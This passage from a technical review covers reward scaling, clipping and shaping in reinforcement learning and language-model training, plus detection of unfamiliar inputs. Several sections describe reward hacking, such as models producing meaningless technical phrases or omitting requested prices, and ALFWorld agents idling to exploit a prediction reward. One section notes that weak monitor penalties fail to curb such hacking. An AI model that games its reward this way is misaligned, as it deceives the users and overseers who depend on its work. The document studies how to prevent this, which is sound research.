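The program calculates a target by converting the next prediction back to the original scale, multiplying it by γ, adding the reward, and compressing the result. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021), this method became the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari. DeepMind used it in a series of agents leading to Agent57, the best Atari agent at the time.

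Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, use a stronger compression in DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict the results of its actions and trains on the predicted sequences. Their function, symlog, is

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

It barely changes values near zero and, unlike an ordinary logarithm, also works for negative numbers.

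| Original value | Clipped | Square-root-like function h | Symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.0 | 4.62 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 199 | 9.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,999 | 13.8 |

Both functions preserve the order of values. With symlog, each hundredfold increase in a value adds at most about 4.6 to the result, so an extreme value's influence grows very slowly. The square-root-like function compresses large values less than a square root would, because its linear term, 0.01z, contributes most of the result when z is above 10,000.

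That linear term limits how much a small error can grow when the program converts a prediction back to the original scale. Dann and Thangarajah consider the logarithm unsafe as a direct replacement because it has no such limit. Even with the linear term, the proof that training converges in games with random outcomes requires γ below about 0.02, while Pohlen and colleagues used 0.999. They also prove that compression leaves the best policy unchanged in games without randomness.

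Clipping can hide a rare disaster, as in the stock-trading example. Compression can also hide one when outcomes are random. Suppose an action earns 1 point 99% of the time and loses 10,000 points the other 1% of the time. Its true average is −99. The table shows the value each method would assign to this action after enough training, converted back to points where necessary.

| Method | Value of the action |
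|---|---|
| Rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 | +0.98 |
| Square-root-like function h | −5.3 |
| Symlog with squared error | +0.81 |
| Pop-Art | −99 |
| DreamerV3's method for rewards and totals | −99 |

An agent that uses clipping or symlog with squared error would prefer this action to doing nothing. Pop-Art gets the right average because it only shifts and rescales the targets.

DreamerV3 limits the size of a training step without discarding the size of a reward or penalty, because it predicts probabilities. Hafner and colleagues use symlog with squared error for other quantities, but for rewards and total future rewards, the network assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of values, spaced exponentially between about −485 million and 485 million. Its prediction is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities. When a target lies between two values, training raises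 the probabilities of both, favoring the closer one. The size of the gradient on the network's score for each value is the gap between its target and predicted probabilities, so it can never exceed 1, whether the target is 10 or 10 million. But a 1% probability of losing 10,000 still lowers the prediction by 100.

The part of DreamerV3 that chooses actions needs separate protection from outliers. It divides the gap between actual and predicted total reward by the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of recent totals, or by 1 if that range is less than 1. As with the median-distance scale for GRPO, a few outliers do not shrink the training signal from ordinary results, but the outliers themselves are not capped. With a range of 10, a total 10,000 above the prediction still counts as 1,000.

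### When large rewards drown out small ones

Learning from unclipped rewards can fail if an agent must master a low-scoring stage before it reaches a high-scoring one. Dann and Thangarajah built two games to test this. In Ponglantis, the agent plays Pong for rewards of 1 until it has scored 10 points, then moves to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. In Exponential Pong, the reward doubles each time the player scores.

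Pop-Art made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong stage of Ponglantis, probably because the first large rewards increased σ so much that the learning signal from Pong almost disappeared. An agent using the square-root-like function made some progress in Atlantis, but both methods essentially failed at Exponential Pong. In easier versions of Ponglantis, the square-root-like function worked when rewards jumped about a hundredfold, while Pop-Art learned reliably only when the jump was about tenfold.

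Their alternative, Spectral DQN, divides each reward among buckets of width 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For example, a reward of 6.5 fills the first two buckets and 87.5% of the third, giving (1, 1, 0.875, 0, …). The agent learns a separate prediction for each bucket, and these are multiplied by the bucket widths and summed to recover the full value. Each bucket's reward stays between −1 and 1, so no reward can create an enormous training target, but the agent can still distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

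Spectral DQN did much better than both other methods in Ponglantis and learned to beat the computer player in Exponential Pong. It also beat both methods in three of six standard Atari games, but did worse in Centipede than the method that used the square-root-like function. Weighting each bucket's training error by the bucket's width removed Spectral DQN's advantage in Ponglantis and Exponential Pong, because the largest rewards then dominated training again.

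### Testing DreamerV3's methods in PPO

DreamerV3 achieved strong results on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, but it combines many techniques. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added several of these techniques to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. They tested them on 57 Atari games, with and without reward clipping, and on 35 simulated control tasks whose total rewards already lie between 0 and 1,000.

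Without reward clipping, the full set of techniques restored most of the performance that PPO has with clipping, but the result was still slightly worse. Symlog accounted for most of the improvement. Adding the techniques to PPO with clipping made little difference. On the control tasks, they lowered performance. Predicting probabilities over fixed values, the method that preserves rare losses in the example above, made PPO worse even when combined with symlog.

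These results support using symlog when rewards vary widely and the designer does not want to clip them, but give little reason to add it when rewards already have a sensible range. The Atari comparison may also understate the harm from clipping, because it uses the median score across games. An agent could fail in several games where the size of a reward matters without changing the median much. The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to DreamerV3 itself, which differs from PPO in many ways.

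### Keeping large losses visible

Atari scores are a poor test of whether an agent responds to danger. The main danger in many games is losing a life, and Pohlen and colleagues explain that most researchers end the training episode when that happens. An action that leads to death then has a value of 0, because no more rewards follow. Clipping preserves this signal, so an agent can learn to avoid death without ever receiving a large penalty, and its score does not show how it would respond to a rare loss of 10,000.

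Atari scores are also always correct, whereas a learned reward can be wrong. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied agents whose rewards come from a classifier that is still learning. In one task, the agent moved a small window over a picture to identify a digit. The usual reward is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer, minus a constant, which falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Replacing it with a clipped linear function of the probability made training faster and more stable. This result is better evidence than the Atari experiments that limiting rewards can reduce the harm from scoring errors.

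If the designer's main concern is a real catastrophe, another option is to compress gains but not losses. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested such a function on agents with several separate objectives. For each objective, they transform the predicted total x as follows and then add the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

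A loss of 1 counts as −1.7, so a gain of 4.6 in another objective can offset it. A loss of 3 counts as −19, and offsetting it takes a gain of about 190 million. A mistaken gain of 1 million counts as only 13.8, so a loss of 2.7 cancels it.

The researchers tested the function in four small grid worlds. In Breakable Bottles, the agent earns 25 points for each bottle it delivers and loses 1 point per step. If it carries two bottles, it may drop one, which breaks. A separate objective penalizes bottles on the ground. The researchers judged the agent by a hidden score that subtracts 50 points for every bottle left on the ground at the end. In Unbreakable Bottles, the agent can pick up bottles it drops. In Doors, the agent should close doors behind it, and in Sokoban, it should avoid getting a box stuck in a corner.

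The experiments compared the function with a plain sum of the objectives and with an earlier method that puts safety first up to a set threshold and only then considers the task. The table shows the average hidden score after 5,000 training episodes.

| Task | Plain sum | Safety threshold | Asymmetric function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
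| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −4.0 | 40.0 | 4.4 |

The asymmetric function matched the threshold method in three tasks and learned them faster, but did much worse in Sokoban. Multiplying the safety penalty by 10 raised its Sokoban score to 40, so the failure came from the scale of the penalty. Too large a penalty also caused problems. In Breakable Bottles, multiplying it by 100 lowered the asymmetric function's average hidden score during training from 6.5 to −3.5, while the plain sum's score rose from 1.5 to 6.1.

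This sensitivity is a serious drawback because the exponential gives a false loss as much influence as a real one. If a faulty reading lowers one objective's total to −10, the function converts that total to −22,025. Smith and colleagues designed the function for values mostly between −3 and 3, and a loss of 10,000 would produce a number too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. Losses must also be tracked as a separate objective. If a program adds a gain of 50 and a loss of 10 before applying the function, the result is a gain of 40, and the loss gets no special weight.

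Another experiment shows why the function compresses gains without capping them. An agent had to balance its supplies of food and drink, and could also collect gold. Smith and colleagues compared their function with an older one, −e^(−x), which treats losses almost identically but levels off for gains. When they made gold 16 times as valuable, the agent with the older function spent 40 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, while the agent with the logarithm spent 258 and gave up only a little food and drink.

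Agents that strongly avoid losses can stop acting when every option carries some risk. Agents using the threshold method sometimes stalled this way early in training. For such cases, Smith and colleagues propose comparing the loss-averse choice with the choice based on a plain sum. Under their proposal, the agent should ask a person for guidance if the loss-averse rule blocks the plain-sum choice and the agent has no other usable plan.

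## Experiments on limiting rewards in language-model training

Language models trained on learned rewards are prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated, without doing what the designers wanted. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from its training runs. One model, asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, produced a meaningless string of technical phrases. Another, asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, praised Caribbean beaches at length but gave no prices.

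### Turning scores into preference probabilities

Fu and colleagues propose a method called Preference as Reward (PAR), which trains the language model with the reward

σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score for the new answer, and r_ref is its score for an answer to the same prompt from the reference model, a copy of the language model from before this stage of training. The same formula links scores to preferences when the reward model is trained, so PAR's reward is the estimated probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. An answer that scores 2 points above its reference gets a reward of 0.88, and one that scores 200 points above gets almost exactly 1.

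A reward model's scores have no natural zero. If ordinary answers to a prompt score around 8, the plain sigmoid σ(r) is almost flat there, so training barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Subtracting r_ref centers the scores so that they start near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. In the experiments, the centered sigmoid and tanh both did better than the uncentered versions, and one reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

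For their main comparison, the researchers used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and about 33,000 pairs of answers from the public dataset UltraFeedback Binarized. They first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. They then trained a reward model, which picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs, and used it for one pass of PPO training. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length, which can sway a judge.

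| Reward used in training | Win rate against starting model | Answer length relative to starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Score standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 |
| Score clipped to one running standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid of centered score | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Score from a reward model with averaged weights | 60.7% | 1.2 |
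| Score rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Clipping did no better than the unshaped score, even though it limits every reward. Fu and colleagues do not explain why, but a likely reason is that the limits move with the running average of the scores. If scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling is 3. Once the model's answers average 10, the ceiling is about 11. No single answer can earn much more than the running average, but the average can keep rising in small steps. In runs with a fixed ceiling on the score, a lower ceiling reduced hacking, which fits this explanation. Repeating the failed clipping run with its limits frozen at their initial values would be a more direct test.

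Min-max rescaling also has moving limits, yet it worked well for one pass through the data. If the program keeps every extreme it has seen, the range can only widen, so each new high or low reduces the rescaled value of an additional point of reward. That protection did not last through a second pass, when win rates fell for min-max rescaling and the averaged reward model but stayed high for PAR. The log-sigmoid is bounded above but not below, so a very low score can still have unlimited influence.

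A bounded reward can still lead to reward hacking if it rises mainly at high scores. The researchers tried the curve 1/(1 + e^(−3(x−3))), where x is the centered score. Like PAR's curve, it lies between 0 and 1, but it is almost flat at x = 0 and steepest at x = 3. The model learned slowly at first and later began reward hacking. A separate measurement suggests why. The reward model's estimated preference tracked the judge's win rates up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a centered score of 1.4, and became unreliable above that. Raising the score beyond 1.4 can add at most 0.2 to the reward under PAR, whereas more than 99% of the shifted curve's reward comes from that range.

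The contrast between 0.1% and 70.8% overstates what PAR adds for a developer who stops training at the right time. Fu and colleagues say PAR has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best model saved during a run. Its main benefit is a longer period in which stopping is safe. They mention no repeated runs, so PAR's four-point lead over min-max rescaling could be chance, though the 70-point gap almost certainly is not.

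### A smaller effect under GRPO

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and uses its predictions to calculate advantages. The critic learns by minimizing squared error, so very large rewards make accurate prediction harder, and the critic's errors then distort the updates to the language model. Fu and colleagues think PAR works largely by keeping the critic stable, and the critic's loss was smaller and steadier in their PAR runs. Their theorem on this point gives little support, because it limits the variance of the critic's targets only to 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at their discount factor of 0.999. A single final reward between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4, which is a simpler and more informative limit.

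GRPO has no critic, so on this account it should benefit less from reward shaping. The researchers tested this with four base models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons. Under PPO, the win rate with unshaped rewards fell to zero for Gemma2-9B and also collapsed for Llama 3.1 8B, while PAR kept both stable. Under GRPO, no run collapsed this way, but Llama's win rate with unshaped rewards fell from about 68% to 52% as the reward kept rising. With PAR, it fell less, to about 62%. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped reward did slightly better than PAR, with a win rate of 84% against 81%.

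GRPO's own normalization probably contributes too, since it already limits large advantages and partly reverses the sigmoid's compression.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparison pairs, without a separate reward model. It reached a win rate of about 74% on Llama, well above PAR with GRPO. Where good comparison data exist, avoiding a separate reward model may therefore work better than limiting its scores. GPT-5-nano judged the answers in these tests. Two of the researchers also rated 200 pairs of answers from the PAR run with PPO on Gemma2-2B. Their ratings gave win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano's judgments.

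### Median baselines for small groups

GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so a small group gives a noisy baseline. An answer with a reward of 1.5 gets a positive advantage if the only other answer earned 0, but a negative one if the other earned 2. In *MC-GRPO*, Youngeun Kim measured how often this noise reverses the direction of an update. Kim generated 128 answers to each of 250 prompts, drew random groups of 2, 4 and 8, and checked whether each answer's advantage had the same sign as in the full set. Reversals were most common in the smallest groups, and using the median as the baseline made them rarer. In a separate experiment, reversing 5% of the signs during training lowered accuracy by about 4%.

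Kim's method samples one extra answer so that the group has an odd number of answers and one of them has the median reward. It subtracts the median reward from each reward, then divides by the median distance of the rewards from that median. The median answer then has an advantage of zero and is dropped, leaving the intended number of answers for the update. The table shows accuracy with the ordinary method, then with the median method. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 contains harder competition problems.

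| Model and test | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 78.9% → 83.5% | 81.3% → 84.0% | 84.5% → 84.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 76.6% → 77.9% | 77.3% → 79.7% | 79.0% → 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 65.0% → 68.6% | 67.8% → 70.2% | 70.0% → 70.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 78.8% → 81.9% | 80.2% → 82.8% | 80.2% → 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 72.2% → 76.8% | 74.4% → 76.6% | 75.8% → 77.0% |

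The median method's gains do not seem to come from the extra answer it samples. In a control with Qwen3-1.7B, Kim sampled one more answer but kept the mean baseline, then dropped the answer with the smallest advantage. With groups of four, accuracy was 80.4%, slightly below ordinary GRPO and well below the median method's 84.0%. The control is less clear for groups of two, because the paper lists the median method as sampling four answers in one table and three in another.

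These experiments are better evidence about sampling noise than about faulty rewards, because a program checked every answer against a known solution. Kim notes that reward models and human preferences may behave differently. Kim also mentions no repeated runs, though the direction of the result is consistent across five models.

When most rewards are tied, the formula could give a rare success, or a rare scoring error, an enormous weight unless another training step limits it. For rewards of 0, 0 and 2, for example, the median and the median distance from it are both zero. The wrong answers then have no effect on the update, and the size of the correct answer's advantage depends entirely on a tiny constant that the program adds to avoid dividing by zero.

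### Robust advantages and token weights

RoVR-GSPO, the complete training method from Li and colleagues, combines their bounded map for rewards with protection for a second quantity. The map kept 52% of the contrast in the test on saved rewards.

It builds on group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that gives each answer a weight based on how much the model has changed since generating it. If ℓₜ is the logarithm of the new probability of token t divided by the old one, an answer with T tokens has the weight

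q = exp((ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T)/T)

The exponent is an ordinary mean, so one extreme token can distort the weight of the whole answer. Li and colleagues replace the mean with a smooth robust average.

The experiments used two models, trained on 7,500 mathematics problems with 16 answers per problem and tested on five benchmarks. The table gives the average gain over ordinary GSPO, in percentage points, based on three runs per setting.

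| Model | Rewards from an answer checker | Rewards from a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The gains were larger with a reward model, as one would expect if part of the benefit comes from resisting scoring errors. But limiting rewards accounts for only a small part of the improvement. For Qwen with the reward model, the robust advantages alone raised average accuracy by 1.0 point, the robust token weights alone by 2.2, and the two together by 4.0. The test on saved rewards used extreme errors. If errors that large are rare in ordinary training, a big improvement on that test would probably not produce an equally big gain in accuracy.

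A similar test on saved answers examined the token weights. The robust average reduced the shift in log q by 26% when the researchers disturbed one token by 16 standard deviations, and by 87% when they disturbed a continuous stretch covering 20% of the answer. After an upward disturbance of that length, about 48% of answers still crossed one of GSPO's clipping limits, the same as with the ordinary mean. The limits are 0.9997 and 1.0004, so even a much smaller shift is often enough to cross one.

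The results on other tasks come from single runs. On summaries of government reports, a standard measure of word overlap rose from 0.309 to 0.333 for Qwen but only from 0.552 to 0.553 for OLMo. On a tool-use task, the score rose from 1.92 to 2.01, but each figure is the best of four checks on the same 80 prompts.

The evidence for Chen and colleagues' method, which replaces rewards with ranks, is also mixed. Its accuracy on MathVision, a test of visual mathematics, fell from 56.6% to 50.5% when they restored ordinary normalization, and to 52.8% when they instead removed their token weights, so ranks seem to matter more there. They ran this comparison only on the three benchmarks where the full method did well. On WeMath, another visual mathematics test, the full method scored 45.6%, compared with 56.6% for ordinary GRPO and 54.1% before training. Without the same comparison on WeMath, it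 is unclear whether the ranks or the token weights caused the loss.

### When normalization amplifies a small reward

Dividing by a group's standard deviation limits the effect of a huge reward, but it also enlarges small differences. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows that this can ruin a training run. The main experiments use ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. The agent has up to 50 steps and earns 10 for success and 0 for failure. Success is rare at first, so Wang added a small reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. If Φₜ is the accuracy of the prediction at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1, the extra reward is

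λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

with λ = 0.1. Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to λ times the difference between the last and first accuracy, so they can never total more than 0.1. That looks negligible beside a reward of 10.

The trouble starts when every attempt in a group fails. All of them then have the same task reward, and nearly all the remaining variation can come from the prediction rewards. If sᵢ is the total change in accuracy for attempt i, s̄ is the group's average and σₛ is its standard deviation, the advantage is

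λ(sᵢ − s̄)/(λσₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄)/σₛ

The factor λ cancels, so four failed attempts with extra rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the rewards had been 0, 1, 2 and 3. The effect was stronger in Wang's program, where advantages reached 5 to 9, because the program normalized over individual steps, up to 200 per group.

All eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and this normalization collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. They eventually predicted their next observation perfectly, but used all 50 steps and completed almost no tasks. Reducing λ to 0.03 or 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, as expected from the algebra. The table shows Wang's results from changing one part of the setup at a time, using a model with 4 billion parameters.

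| Training setup | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, ignoring groups in which every attempt fails | 39.6% |
| Random extra reward with the same variance | 23.4% |

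Removing the division was enough to prevent the collapse, which is strong evidence that the division was a cause. The random reward did serious harm but did not produce the same collapse, so the worst failures seem to require a reward that the agent can learn to exploit. Many of these setups had only one run, and each figure averages six checks of 32 tasks, so the differences among the three results near 50% mean little. The gap between 1% and 50% is more reliable, because Wang found the same collapse with models of three sizes.

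Timing also mattered. Phasing out the prediction reward early, while performance was still improving, avoided the collapse. When the division was removed 70 steps after a collapse, the agent still completed no tasks at any of the next 11 checks.

A bound on a reward therefore offers little protection if a later step rescales the reward. GRPO could magnify small differences between PAR's rewards when all the answers in a group score nearly alike, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Removing this division also removes the limit of √(G − 1) on a faulty reward's advantage. A designer who does this needs another limit on large rewards, such as a fixed ceiling.

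### Wrong labels and minority views

The human comparisons used to train a reward model can also contain errors. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) studies this problem for DPO. For each pair of answers, DPO calculates a probability p that the recorded preference is right, based on how training has changed the model's probabilities of the two answers. The loss is −log p, as in ordinary classification, so a label's influence is again 1 − p and is greatest when p is close to 0.

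Fujisawa and colleagues prove that in DPO and four of its variants, a label's influence does not return to zero as its disagreement with the model becomes extreme. Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the influence by p^γ, where p is the probability the model assigns to the labeled preference and γ = 2 in their experiments. Like Tukey's biweight, this preserves some influence for labels that disagree mildly and removes it for those that disagree extremely. A label's influence falls from 0.5 to 0.125 at p = 0.5, and from 0.99 to about 0.0001 at p = 0.01.

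The trained model can then estimate what share of the labels are wrong and pick out the least likely ones. On Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, removing these labels improved the results of several training methods. The estimate assumes that a correct model would give nearly zero probability to a wrong label. One of the controlled experiments meets this assumption more easily than real data would. The researchers used a sentiment classifier to decide which of two film-review texts was more positive, then reversed some of the labels, so every reversed label was an error.

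People can disagree without anyone making an error. Suppose that 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the other 10% sincerely prefer B, and p is the model's probability for A. The ordinary DPO loss is lowest at p = 0.9, which preserves the size of the minority. With γ = 2, the Hölder-DPO loss for one label is 2p³ − 3p², and averaging it over all the raters gives

0.8(2p³ − 3p²) − 0.1

The loss falls steadily as p rises from 0 to 1, so training on this pair alone would push the model toward complete certainty that A is better. The same would happen if only 51% preferred A. This follows from the loss function and is not an experimental result. In practice, limited training and evidence from other pairs would keep p below 1. But the method is designed to discount strong disagreement, and it cannot distinguish a careless rater from one who noticed a danger that the others missed.

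Taking the median of several people's ratings raises the same problem. With votes coded as 0 for B and 1 for A, the median is the majority's choice. With graded ratings, five people might score an answer's safety as 9, 9, 9, 8 and 1, giving a mean of 7.2 and a median of 9. The median is the better summary if the 1 was a slip, but it hides a real danger if that rater was the only one to spot a harmful instruction. A developer can train on the median and still catch such cases by sending any answer with a very low rating to someone for review.

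### Too much caution and too small a penalty

Protection against reward errors can also discard useful information. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares two ways of preparing for an inaccurate reward model. Standard distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the policy with the highest reward under the worst plausible errors. The paper's alternative minimizes the worst plausible regret, which is the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same true rewards.

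For example, suppose two answers have scores of 1 and 0, and the errors in those scores may add up to 2. Standard DRO ignores the scores and gives each answer a probability of 50%, because an adversary would lower the score of whichever answer was more likely. Minimizing regret gives the higher-scoring answer 75%, which uses the scores but still hedges against an error. Training experiments used a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The best score during training was 1.43 with the regret method, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with ordinary PPO and 0.79 with standard DRO, which was so cautious that it did worse than no special protection.

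Developers sometimes subtract from the reward when a monitor flags an answer. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that small or infrequent penalties did not reduce reward hacking. If a designer clips penalties as tightly as ordinary rewards, harmful behavior can still increase the model's average reward. A suitable limit on a penalty therefore depends on how much reward the behavior can gain and how often the monitor detects it.

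## Tests of trained networks on unusual inputs

Limits on gradients and rewards affect what a network learns, but a trained network will still receive inputs unlike any in its training data. Its outputs may not indicate that these inputs are unusual.

### Confidence far from the training data

An image classifier computes a score for each category and converts the scores f₁, …, f_K into probabilities with the softmax function:

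p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

The highest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. Ideally, it would fall when an image resembles nothing in the training data. But Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), scaling up almost any input far enough brings the confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

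A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. The argument runs as follows:

- For a fixed pattern of active units, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so each score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.
- Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there.
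- In that last region, the score of category k is αs_k + a_k, where s_k and a_k are constants. The category with the largest s_k eventually leads, and its lead over every other category grows in proportion to α.

For example, if two categories have scores of 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2, the gap between them is 0.2α − 1. The confidence is 73% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 50. The theorem assumes that no two categories share the same linear part in any region, which almost always holds in practice.

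The softmax limits every output to at most 1, but an output of 1 means complete certainty, so the limit offers no protection against overconfidence. Dividing all the scores by a constant first, a common correction for overconfidence, only means that the input must be scaled by a larger α to produce the same confidence. Radial basis function networks do not have this problem because their units respond only near particular training examples. Far from those examples, all the scores converge and the probabilities become nearly equal.

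Hein and colleagues also scaled up images of random noise until trained classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Pixel brightness has a fixed range, so most of the scaled images were not valid pictures, and the theorem does not strictly apply to valid ones. But when the researchers clipped the pixels to that range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence.

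Their remedy is to add noise images to the training data, alter each one slightly to make the network as confident as possible, and train the network to be less confident on the result. On CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence on such noise from 100% to 11%, close to the 10% of a random guess, without increasing the error rate on normal pictures. However, the training did not teach the network to recognize unfamiliar objects in general. Its average confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things, stayed at 76%.

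### Capping activations to detect unfamiliar images

Capping activations inside the network can stop the scores from growing. If every activation in the last hidden layer lies between 0 and c, the gap between two categories' scores is at most c times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, plus a constant, however extreme the input. With hundreds of units, this bound can still be high enough to allow near-certainty, so it does not show on its own that a cap is useful.

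Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, tested such a cap as a way to detect unfamiliar images. Their method needs no retraining:

1. Record the last hidden layer's activations on familiar images, and set c at their 90th percentile.
2. For a new image, replace every activation above c with c.
3. Compute the category scores from the capped activations and combine them into one familiarity score, usually log(e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K)).
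4. Flag the image as unfamiliar if this score is below a threshold that 95% of familiar images exceed.

Capping activations works because familiar images produce fairly even activations, while unfamiliar ones tend to produce a few very large ones. In a simplified example, a layer has four units and the familiarity score is the sum of their activations. A familiar image gives 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, for a total of 2.0. An unfamiliar one gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0, for a total of 3.6, so it appears more familiar. Capping each activation at 1 lowers the unfamiliar image's total to 1.6 and leaves the familiar image's at 2.0.

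The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that the detector missed when used with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Papers in this field call this share the false-positive rate because they count "familiar" as the positive result.

| Unfamiliar images | Missed without cap | Missed with cap |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 55.7% | 20.4% |
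| SUN (scenes) | 59.3% | 24.2% |
| Places (scenes) | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| Textures | 53.7% | 47.3% |
| Average | 58.4% | 31.4% |

The improvement was smaller for networks trained on CIFAR-100, where misses fell from 71.9% to 59.6%, and on CIFAR-10, where they fell from 35.6% to 32.9%. The developers ran these tests themselves, all on image classifiers. But they chose the percentile for the ImageNet tests using random noise rather than the test images, which makes the result more credible.

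Detection depends heavily on the level of the cap. On ImageNet, a cap at the 99th percentile left 44.6% of unfamiliar images undetected. A cap at the 65th percentile left 74.6% undetected, which is worse than no cap. Capping at the 90th percentile lowered accuracy on familiar images from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid that loss by using the capped activations only for detection and the original ones for classification.

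The large activations are partly due to batch normalization, which rescales each unit using its mean and variance on the training data. When Sun, Guo and Li used the mean and variance of a batch of unfamiliar images instead, the extreme activations disappeared. But capping activations also helped in networks with two other kinds of normalization, so batch normalization cannot be the only cause.

The extreme activations in these tests contained information about danger, but the original score counted them as evidence of familiarity. The cap reduced that mistake. According to the researchers' analysis, the cap also removes more activation from unfamiliar images on average, so a designer could use the amount removed as a second warning signal.

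### Extreme activations in language models

Even on ordinary text, language models produce a few internal values, or activations, that are far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, the four largest activations in one measurement were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. These large activations always appeared in the same two positions of the vector, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. In the 70-billion-parameter version, some activations exceeded 15,000.

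The researchers tested whether these values mattered by changing them in the layer where they first appeared. Setting four of them to zero reduced LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five tests from 69.0% to 36.8%. Setting the same number of medium-sized activations to zero did no harm. Replacing the extreme values with their averages from other texts also did no harm, so they work like a built-in constant: the model depends on their being large but makes little use of their small variations.

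The largest of these activations averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. A value of 2,600 is therefore normal in that position. A value of 0 would be 18 standard deviations below the average, even though it would look normal beside the rest of the vector. A test for anomalies inside a network therefore needs to compare each value with earlier values in the same position.

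*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models and found that not all of them depend on their extreme activations. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to guessing among five equally likely tokens.

| Model | Unchanged | Extremes set to zero | Extremes set to their mean |
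|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
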